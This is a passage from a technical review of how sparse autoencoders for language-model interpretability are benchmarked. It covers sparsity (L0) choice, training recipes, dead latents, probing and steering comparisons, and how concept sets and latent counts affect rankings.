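where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so a small tilt always helps. On other inputs the tilt does some harm, but the harm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$ and is negligible at first. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct features even if it starts there.

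The theorem predicts some mixing even between unrelated features, but the trained SAEs showed none when the correlation was removed. This may be because the trained SAEs have bias terms, which can make up for the average contribution of the missing features.

The consequences for benchmarks are clearest in a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the correct features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0, as most papers on new architectures do, would therefore favor the trained SAE over the correct one.

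An L0 that is too high does less harm than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent mixed features together. Two SAEs with the same final L0 can also differ in quality because of how they reached it. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but SAEs that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

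### Where the right L0 lies in language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so the evidence there is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. On a benchmark of over 100 sparse probing tasks, scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 on both models. They also measured how similar an SAE's decoder directions are to one another:

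$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. On both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumps as L0 falls below about 200, which is close to the L0 where probing scores peak. However, on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it is nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend it mainly for detecting an L0 that is too low.

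For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer SAEBench uses, the estimated correct L0 is about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100. If this estimate is correct, Matryoshka SAEs lead mainly where every design is too sparse, and their lead fades at about the L0 where the other designs start to work properly. Part of their advantage might then come from tolerating low L0 better.

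That reading is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate relies heavily on sparse probing, and SAEs do best on other metrics at quite different L0 values. On synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents even when L0 is close to its true value. A more direct test would compare Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on many probing tasks at L0 values from 100 to 400.

The right L0 also seems to depend on the architecture. On layer 12, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behave alike at low L0, but JumpReLU SAEs do much better on sparse probing at high L0. Their $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at an L0 of roughly 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these differences arise because JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK in effect uses one threshold for all of them. With a single threshold, some latents can fire too often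 while others fire too rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750.

The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the right L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, because a narrower SAE has fewer features to represent. An L0 that suits a 65k SAE may therefore be too high for a 4k one, so comparing widths at equal L0 could disadvantage one of them.

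### Precision, recall and the best L0

With synthetic data, researchers can check when each latent fires as well as which direction it has learned. A latent's precision is the share of its firings in which the matching feature is present. Its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires. In *SynthSAEBench*, a higher L0 increases recall and lowers precision, because more latents fire on each input, including some whose matching features are absent.

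The L0 that gives the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, differs by architecture. Chanin measured F1 for five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, on data with a true L0 of 34. F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs, but for ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs it fell steadily as L0 rose, so it was highest at 15, the lowest value tested.

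This need not contradict the finding that too low an L0 is especially harmful, because that finding is about the directions that latents learn, while F1 measures when they fire. Chanin also scored how closely the decoder directions match the true features, and that score rose gently with L0 or levelled off. Someone who wants latents that reliably detect a concept may therefore need a lower L0 than someone who wants accurate directions for steering a model.

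Matryoshka SAEs may do best at a higher L0 than other architectures partly because of a training problem. At an L0 of 15, many of their latents are dead, meaning they almost never fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think these dead latents, rather than the nested design, cause the drop in quality. They reduced the number of dead latents by changing an auxiliary term in the training loss, but did not eliminate them.

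### Alternatives to equal L0

If the best L0 differs by architecture, an evaluator could compare each design at its own best value. In the made-up example, A at an L0 of 40 would beat B at an L0 of 80 by 0.40 to 0.33. This removes the disadvantage for designs that need more latents, but the evaluator first has to choose a metric for "best". The best L0 might be above 400 for TPP and much lower for autointerp. Choosing the L0 with the same metric that decides the ranking also rewards luck, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates how good a design is, especially if the design has more runs. A person who wants to read the active latents one by one may also prefer an SAE with an L0 of 50 to a slightly better one with an L0 of 400.

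Another option is to compare designs by description length, the number of bits it takes to write down an activation using the SAE. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) takes this approach, which accounts for width as well as sparsity. In a simple code, identifying one latent out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, and identifying one out of 4,096 takes 12. If both SAEs have an L0 of 40, the wider one needs 640 bits per token to list its active latents and the narrower one needs 480, before adding the activation values.

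Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method requires all the SAEs to reconstruct about equally well. SAEs of the same width with different L0 values generally don't, so the method can't determine the right L0 for a given width. Requiring equal reconstruction also reintroduces the problem from the synthetic experiments, where the SAE with mixed features reconstructed better than the correct one.

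Whole curves are still the safest basis for a ranking, provided they extend well past an L0 of 200. Readers can then see where the curves cross and how well each design performs at its best, and can choose the L0 that suits their purpose.

### How L0 depends on the text

An L0 value is an average over a particular set of texts, so two SAEs that match on one set may differ on another. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the Pile in passages of 1,024 tokens but measured L0 on OpenWebText in passages of 128 tokens. A TopK SAE with k = 80 keeps 80 latents per token on both datasets. ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs don't fix this number, so their L0 may change from one dataset to the other. The L0 of a BatchTopK SAE can also change, because researchers usually replace its selection of the top latents across a batch with a fixed threshold after training.

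The tests use still other kinds of text. SCR uses biographies and product reviews, and sparse probing includes source code and several European languages. If a JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE both have an L0 of 80 on web pages but the JumpReLU SAE uses 110 latents per token on source code, the comparison on source code is no longer at equal sparsity. Evaluators could check for this with little extra compute by measuring L0 on each test's text.

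## How much tuning each method and baseline receives

Two SAEs with the same L0 can still differ because one of them had training settings that suited it better. Every design has a learning rate, a batch size and a training length, and many have settings of their own, such as the sizes of the nested SAEs in a Matryoshka SAE. An evaluator can train every design with the same settings, spend the same effort on tuning each one, or tune each one until it stops improving. All of these are reasonable ideas of a fair comparison, but they can pick different winners. Here are made-up scores for three designs:

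| | Same settings for all | Best of 5 tuning runs | Best of 50 tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Design B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Design C | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

A performs best when all three methods use the same settings, perhaps because someone chose those settings while working on a similar design. B has one important setting, and five runs are enough to find a good value for it. C has several settings that interact, so it needs a long search, but it then performs best of the three.

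The first column is the relevant one for someone who plans to train one SAE with default settings, while a company that will train SAEs on every layer of a large model can afford the search that C needs. Giving each method equal tuning effort is a natural compromise for a research paper, but it requires a way to measure effort. Counting runs leaves out the weeks a researcher may have spent on a new design before the first formal comparison.

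### The SAEBench training recipe

In SAEBench, the SAEs for a given layer differ only in architecture, width and target L0. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in the suite on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 steps. The learning rate rose from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1,000 steps and fell back to zero over the last 20% of training. In architectures with a sparsity penalty, the penalty rose from zero over the first 5,000 steps.

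All the SAEs also see the same text in the same order, so no design gains an advantage from being trained on different data. But using one recipe doesn't establish whether a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ suits all seven architectures equally well. A Matryoshka SAE adds up several reconstruction errors, while a ReLU SAE adds a penalty to a single one, so there is no particular reason to expect the same learning rate to be best for both. Sweeping three or four learning rates for each architecture, at one width and one L0, would show how much this matters.

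Some settings exist in only one design, so they can't be matched across designs. For example, JumpReLU has a bandwidth, which determines how close an activation must be to a latent's threshold before training adjusts that threshold. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from SAEBench's procedure for JumpReLU, then changed the bandwidth, the initial threshold and the initial size of the latents to values that worked better on synthetic data. With these changes, JumpReLU did about as well as BatchTopK, but it might have ranked lower with the original values.

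ReLU SAEs rank last in SAEBench, where their sparsity penalty reaches full strength after only 2% of training. In *SynthSAEBench*, the penalty takes a third of training to reach full strength, and the ReLU SAEs have no trouble with dead latents. Increasing the penalty more slowly might therefore improve the ReLU scores in SAEBench, but probably not by much. Even with the slower increase, ReLU SAEs did poorly on every metric on a version of the synthetic data with a deeper hierarchy of features.

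### Training length and width

To see whether 500 million tokens is enough, Karvonen and colleagues ran their metrics on TopK and ReLU SAEs of width 16k at several points during training, from 0 to 500 million tokens. Many metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that, so stopping too early is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the Matryoshka lead on SCR. The five architectures in the middle of the ranking are much closer together, and their order could still change with more training if some keep improving for longer than others.

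The checkpoints also differ somewhat from shorter training runs, because the learning rate only starts to fall at 400 million tokens. Every checkpoint before the last comes from an SAE still training at the full rate, so some of the late improvement may come from the falling learning rate rather than the extra text. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in quality, and that longer training may be worthwhile for wide SAEs.

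The fixed recipe is hardest to interpret when comparing SAEs of different widths. SAEs of every width are trained on 500 million tokens, and the compute per token grows in proportion to width, so a 65k SAE uses about 16 times as much compute as a 4k one. At equal compute, the 4k SAE would be trained on far more text.

Yet the wide SAE also gets less training per latent. With an L0 of 40, training on 500 million tokens produces 20 billion latent activations, an average of about 4.9 million per latent in a 4k SAE but about 300,000 in a 65k SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the size of the activation vector, which also changed the number of SAE parameters, they scaled the number of training samples by the size ratio to the power of 0.6. They took this rule from the 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues that introduced TopK SAEs. If it also applies to width, a 65k SAE needs 16^0.6 ≈ 5.3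 times as much text as a 4k one, or about 2.6 billion tokens rather than 500 million.

If Matryoshka SAEs need less training text, undertraining could therefore partly explain why ordinary SAEs get worse on absorption and SCR as they get wider while Matryoshka SAEs mostly don't. The checkpoint experiment can't rule this out, because it covers neither Matryoshka SAEs nor the 65k width. Training a few 65k SAEs of both kinds on 2 or 3 billion tokens would test it.

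### Dead latents as a training fault

A training fault can easily look like a weakness of an architecture. For example, Matryoshka scores drop at low L0 on synthetic data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop to dead latents. Their reasoning depends on how SAEs in the TopK family keep latents alive.

A latent that is never in the top k gets no training signal, so it stays dead. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The original Matryoshka work used this loss unchanged, so all dead latents trained on the error of the full SAE. But the first 128 latents in a Matryoshka SAE also have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and they leave a much larger error than all 4,096 latents together. Dead latents among the first 128 should therefore have been trained on that larger error.

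Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested SAE its own auxiliary loss. For the nested SAE made up of the first $m$ latents, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m \left\| \hat{e}_m - (x - \hat{x}_m) \right\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\hat{e}_m$ is what the dead latents that are new at this level predict for the remaining error. The factor $s_m$ shrinks the loss when few latents are dead. With this change, Matryoshka SAEs had fewer dead latents and better scores, especially at low L0. This is good evidence that the training method caused at least part of the drop. Some dead latents remained, so the experiment doesn't show that the drop would disappear completely.

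Dead latents also affect architectures unequally. Matching Pursuit SAEs had none in any setting, and BatchTopK SAEs had some at an L0 of 15, though fewer than Matryoshka SAEs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the synthetic features more strongly correlated, reconstruction improved for every architecture except Matryoshka, and they again suspect that dead latents are the cause.

The standards of fairness conflict over this repair, which gave Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss designed for them but left BatchTopK SAEs with the standard one. This is appropriate if the aim is to see each design at its best, but then BatchTopK SAEs should get a similar search for improvements. Since the new loss helps most at low L0, it probably explains little of the Matryoshka lead at higher L0.

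Evaluators can at least report the share of dead latents next to each score. SAEBench's autointerp metric samples only latents that aren't dead, so half of an SAE's latents could be dead without lowering its score.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Tuning matters even more when SAEs are compared with other methods than when they are compared with each other, because researchers who work on SAEs have less reason to improve the alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by putting serious effort into the baselines. They tested whether SAEs help with probing on 113 binary classification datasets, which later became the basis of sae-probes.

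Their main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the baselines did best, and SAEs from Gemma Scope. An SAE probe selects latents in the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing, but it takes 16 or 128 of them and fits a logistic regression to their values. The baselines apply five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They choose among ten settings for each method. The score is AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

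Kantamneni and colleagues then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. They measured how much adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve this person's results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

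That is perhaps unsurprising, since an ordinary probe needs little help when data is plentiful. The hope was that SAE latents, which are supposed to match concepts already, would help under harder conditions:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain at any share |
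| Label noise | 11 levels, from no labels flipped to half of them | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test examples, such as translated text | SAE probes often did worse |

Under label noise and distribution shift, validation data is a poor guide to test performance, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one case of distribution shift, a latent that fires on "living room" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

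The set-up has biases both for and against SAE probes. SAE probes used only logistic regression, while the baselines used five methods. Adding several SAE probes also gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that does well on validation data by luck. This is a problem with tiny datasets, where many methods get perfect validation scores and the practitioner breaks ties in favour of the SAE probe. On the other hand, Kantamneni and colleagues used some test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which slightly favours the SAEs. When they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, without the validation step, the SAE probe still did worse. The main results held on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs.

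Their most useful result for anyone who runs benchmarks concerns a 2024 report by researchers at Anthropic that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. Anthropic's SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline likewise used the highest value of each entry of the activation vector. Applying the same method to both put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a single entry means little by itself and its maximum over a text is a poor summary.

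Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets with a better baseline, which learns which tokens to pay attention to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ sets how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector $v$ measures the concept. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won changed with each step:

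| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or highest activation | Last token or learned weighting | 8.7% |

Using the whole text did help SAE probes, since 8.7% is still above 2.2%. But more than half of their apparent wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text.

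Other apparent advantages shrank in the same way. For example, one SAE latent helped identify many wrong labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but logistic regression found them too. The latent was still considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than the logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on SAE probes might put them ahead of the baselines. A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues reports that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets after several changes, including converting latent activations to binary values. However, those baselines read only a single token, and when Kantamneni and colleagues tried binary values in their own whole-text experiment, the SAE probes got worse.

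None of this changes the ranking of the SAE architectures. To compare them, Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probes on SAEBench's 16k SAEs, using each architecture at its best L0. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The baselines do change what ranking first means. SAEBench reports that, for all its SAEs, probes on latents clearly beat probes on the same number of individual activation entries. The probes on entries score 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. That shows latents are better units than entries, but someone who only wants an accurate classifier would use the whole activation vector.

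### Steering and the choice of latent

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to move its output towards a concept. Steering with an SAE means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations or fixing the latent at a high value. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways of finding a direction. It used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

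*AxBench* tests both detection, which is recognising a concept in a text, and steering. For steering, a language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. These are the main averages:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
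|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
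| SAE, latent chosen by its description | | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Counts words | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs. For the first row, Wu and colleagues took the concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and tested the latent that each description belongs to. Language models wrote those descriptions, and some are wrong, so having a described latent for every concept is less of an advantage for SAEs than it sounds. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identifies places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description mentions names of researchers and scientific authors.

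Most of the competing methods also had 144 labelled examples per concept. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the best latent for detection, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, slightly above a word-counting baseline and not far below the best methods. The original choice of latent therefore caused most of the SAE's deficit on detection. The new latents were slightly worse than the original ones for steering, since a latent that fires on a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

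Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* that SAE steering improves greatly if one chooses latents by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them. If they are right, the steering results in *AxBench* underrate SAEs because many of the latents it tests are unsuitable for steering.

Later work supports their conclusion more than their explanation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated each latent as a classifier for each tag, dropped rare tags, filtered out latents with a low output score (the measure Arad and colleagues proposed), and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On Gemma-2-9B, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA for several sites.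 LoRA scores around 0.6 on *AxBench* with that model, while SAEs score 0.19 and 0.14, so matching LoRA is more than a threefold improvement.

Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Most of the gain came from matching latents to good labels, which is surprising because better detection hadn't helped steering in *AxBench*. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches among many latents and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list.

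That difference also favors SAEs in the comparison with LoRA. The SAE was tested on the 50 concepts per site that it handled best, while the LoRA score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they are simpler, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had retrained it on them. Wu and colleagues report choosing the steering strength separately for each concept in *AxBench*, not using one strength for all latents as Jørgensen and Hansen describe, so a single shared strength can't explain the gap.

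The replies change the lower part of the *AxBench* ranking. With well-chosen latents and suitable concepts, SAEs can overtake difference in means and come close to LoRA. Prompting stays clearly ahead, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. There is still little evidence that an SAE would beat the simpler methods for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept and can't choose one that the SAE represents well.

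In comparisons between SAE architectures, the choice of latent could easily matter more than the architecture. Steering with more latents does not reliably solve this problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods of ranking latents on three tasks, and steering did not improve consistently with any of them as more top-ranked latents were added. An evaluator who ranks architectures by steering should therefore try at least two ways of choosing latents and check that the same architecture wins with each.

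## The concepts tested and the number of latents allowed

A metric that uses selected latents requires a set of concepts to select them for and a limit on their number. For sparse probing, SCR, TPP, absorption and RAVEL, the evaluator must draw up a list of labelled concepts. Both the list and the limit can change which SAE ranks highest.

### The concepts in SAEBench

| Metric | Concepts |
|---|---|
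| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks on professions, product categories, review sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics |
| SCR | Gender, in four pairs of professions (professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher), and sentiment, in four pairs of Amazon product categories (such as books and CDs) |
| TPP | Five professions and five Amazon product categories |
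| Absorption | First letters of words |
| RAVEL | Country, continent and language of cities, and country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates |

SCR and TPP take all their texts from two datasets, one of short biographies and one of Amazon reviews. Sparse probing uses both of these and three others. Three of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs lead therefore share much of their text, so the five wins are not independent evidence. SCR has the narrowest range of concepts, because the bias it tries to remove in all eight of its class pairs is either gender or sentiment.

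These metrics also involve very few latents. With one latent per task, sparse probing uses at most 35. With N = 20, SCR zeroes at most 160 latents over its eight pairs, and TPP at most 200 over its ten classes. Together, the three metrics involve at most 395 latents, or 0.6% of an SAE with 65k latents. RAVEL and absorption can involve more, because RAVEL learns which latents to copy and the absorption metric searches the whole SAE for latents that fire in place of a letter's main latents. Karvonen and colleagues attribute some of the noise in their results to the small number of concepts.

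With so few concepts, a design can win by luck. Suppose two designs are equally good on average, but the difference between their scores varies from concept to concept with a standard deviation of 0.10. On two independently chosen concepts, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.10/√2 ≈ 0.07, so one design or the other would lead by at least 0.07 about a third of the time. On 113 concepts, the standard deviation would be about 0.009.

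Luck is unlikely to explain the whole Matryoshka lead, because the lead also appears on absorption, which uses unrelated concepts. A bias towards broad concepts is harder to rule out. Concepts with thousands of labelled examples tend to be broad, such as gender, sentiment or text in French, and first letters are broad too. Matryoshka training protects latents for broad concepts. SAEBench has few narrow concepts apart from the individual countries and languages in RAVEL, so a design that represents narrow concepts especially well would gain little on it.

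### The 113 datasets of sae-probes

The datasets behind sae-probes cover a much wider range of concepts. The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* explains that the researchers who collected them wanted to avoid "street-lighting effects", the habit of looking only where it is easy to look. Some tasks are hard even for people, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. Others involve determining whether one sentence follows from another, which borough of New York a place is in, what type of cancer a paper is about, or whether a text message is spam. In 21 of the tasks, the concept is a two-word phrase such as "living room" or "prime factors", which is much narrower than a typical SAEBench concept. Only seven of the 113 datasets come from SAEBench.

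The 113 datasets cover fewer than 113 distinct concepts. For example, three are about US states and three are about US time zones. A probe can also solve some of the tasks without detecting the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma-2-9B SAE that identified each of three news topics with an AUC of about 0.99. The same latent perfectly separated short texts from long ones in an unrelated dataset, so the researchers concluded that it responds to length. An SAE could therefore do very well on these news tasks without having a latent for any of the topics.

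SAEBench uses the same collection of news articles, but the shortcut may not work there because the texts are cut to 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in source code by removing the first 150 characters of each file, so that probes would be less likely to rely on licence notices.

The two suites also differ in how they train and test probes:

| | SAEBench sparse probing | Kantamneni and colleagues |
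|---|---|---|
| Training examples per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Longest text | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Value used for each latent | Average over all tokens | Value at the last token |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, whose strength is chosen on validation data |

An L1 penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric in the 2026 audit and attributes this to both the larger set of tasks and the tuned penalty, but did not test the two separately.

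Some of Chanin's measurements, from four SAEs with 32k latents, help distinguish the two. Two of the SAEs are BatchTopK and two are Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next. On SAEBench's own tasks, this ratio is 4.2 for probes with one latent and 2.8 for probes with ten. On the 113 datasets, it stays between 5.4 and 6.6 for probes with 1 to 16 latents.

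A penalty can do little for a probe with only one weight, so the higher ratio at k = 1 probably comes from the datasets or from the way the probe reads the tokens. The gap is wider at k = 10, as expected if the penalty also helps by stopping the probe from fitting noise in the extra latents. Running each type of probe on the other suite's datasets would separate the effect of the datasets from that of the probe.

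### Whether other concepts change the winner

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) scored the same SAEs on both suites. They propose the Matched Filter SAE, which is related to TopK. It applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then uses a single direction per feature for both detection and reconstruction. With 16k latents on Gemma-2-2B, this design beats the available baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layer 12 and layer 20, but its gains on the 113 datasets are marginal. With 32k latents and an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE does about as well as the Matched Filter SAE on those datasets at layer 12 and better at layer 20.

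The Matryoshka SAE was trained on different data and a different number of tokens, so its win at layer 20 may have little to do with its architecture. The shrinking gain is better evidence that the suites disagree, since the same SAEs were evaluated on both. The gain also shrinks when no SAE is used. Noroozi and colleagues projected the raw activations onto the directions that most affect the model's final layer and trained probes on a few entries of the result. Accuracy improved at both layers on SAEBench's tasks, but on the 113 datasets it improved only slightly at layer 20 and hardly changed at layer 12.

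The best value of L0 can also differ between suites. Noroozi and colleagues compared four values, from 40 to 320, and the new design always did best at 320 on the 113 datasets. On SAEBench's tasks, 320 was among the best values but not always the best.

The choice of suite also affects comparisons between widths. Chanin's audit includes two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and these are their average accuracies over five runs:

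| Test | 16k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench tasks, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| SAEBench tasks, k = 5 | 0.871 | 0.852 |
| 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.806 | 0.800 |

With one latent, the narrower SAE leads by 0.034 on SAEBench's tasks, but the two SAEs tie on the 113 datasets. Someone who used only SAEBench might conclude that the wider SAE splits its concepts over more latents. The tie could mean that splitting mostly affects broad concepts, which make up a larger share of SAEBench. It could also come from the suites' different probes.

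The main comparisons average over datasets, so they don't show which concepts favour which architecture. Kantamneni and colleagues do report that scores vary much more between datasets than between older and newer architectures. More recently, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports averages over the 113 tasks with a margin for five training seeds. That margin measures how much the average changes when the SAE is retrained, not how much a design's advantage varies between concepts.

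A simple remedy is to count the datasets on which one design beats another, so that a few datasets with large gaps don't decide the result. If the 113 datasets were independent, a design would need to win on at least 68 of them to be significantly better at the 5% level. Many of the datasets are related, so the real threshold is higher.

### How the number of latents changes a score

The effect of k in sparse probing depends on how an SAE divides up a concept. Suppose half of the test texts contain a concept. Design A has one latent that fires on 80% of those texts and never on the others, and none of its other latents help. Design B has four latents, each of which fires on a different quarter of the texts that contain the concept. A probe that treats any firing as a "yes" gets these accuracies:

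| Latents allowed | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| k = 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| k = 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A is better for someone who wants to find the concept in one latent, and B for someone who can combine four. When k is very large, a probe can use nearly all of the SAE's latents, so its accuracy depends more on how much information the latents together hold than on whether any one of them matches the concept.

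Karvonen and colleagues tested k = 1, 2 and 5 latents and found that the advantage of SAEs over principal components grows substantially as k rises. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one SAE with up to 512 latents and found that accuracy rose with k on almost every dataset. The rise was mostly smooth, but on a few datasets accuracy jumped at a particular k, as expected when a probe gains a latent it needs. The choice of k can also change rankings. In Chanin's audit, moving from k = 1 to k = 10 partly reversed the order of four similar Matryoshka SAEs.

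For SCR and TPP, zeroing too few latents leaves much of the concept in place, while zeroing too many also removes other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because it is a strict test. Zeroing removes the concept only if the evaluator finds every latent that represents it, whereas steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also represent the concept.

Chanin's scores for the same two Gemma Scope SAEs show how much depends on N:

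| N | SCR, 16k latents | SCR, 65k latents | TPP, 16k latents | TPP, 65k latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

On SCR, the 16k SAE scores clearly higher than the wider SAE up to N = 50 and lower at N = 500. The gap at N = 100 is small enough to be noise. The 16k SAE's score peaks at N = 50, while the wider SAE's peaks at about N = 100. On TPP, the 16k SAE leads throughout, and both SAEs are still improving at N = 500.

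The ranking of architectures depends less on N than the ranking of these two widths does, at least over a moderate range. Karvonen and colleagues found that the relative differences between architectures on SCR and TPP are consistent from N = 5 to N = 50 but not at N = 500, which they consider too many latents for a person to inspect. Their main results use N = 20, within the stable range. Chanin, however, found that SCR and TPP do not rank the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs consistently between low and high N. The two findings are compatible, because Karvonen and colleagues claim stability only up to N = 50.

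### Whether a fixed N puts wide SAEs at a disadvantage

Karvonen and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation than concept splitting for why most wider SAEs score worse on SCR. Removing 20 latents takes out 0.5% of an SAE with 4k latents but only 0.03% of one with 65k.

To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 16k and 65k latents at six values of N from 5 to 500. Architectures without nested training generally still did worse at 65k, and they concluded that the fixed N was not the cause. ReLU SAEs were an exception, since their SCR scores improved with width, as those of Matryoshka SAEs did. ReLU SAEs have no nested training, so something else must also influence how SCR changes with width.

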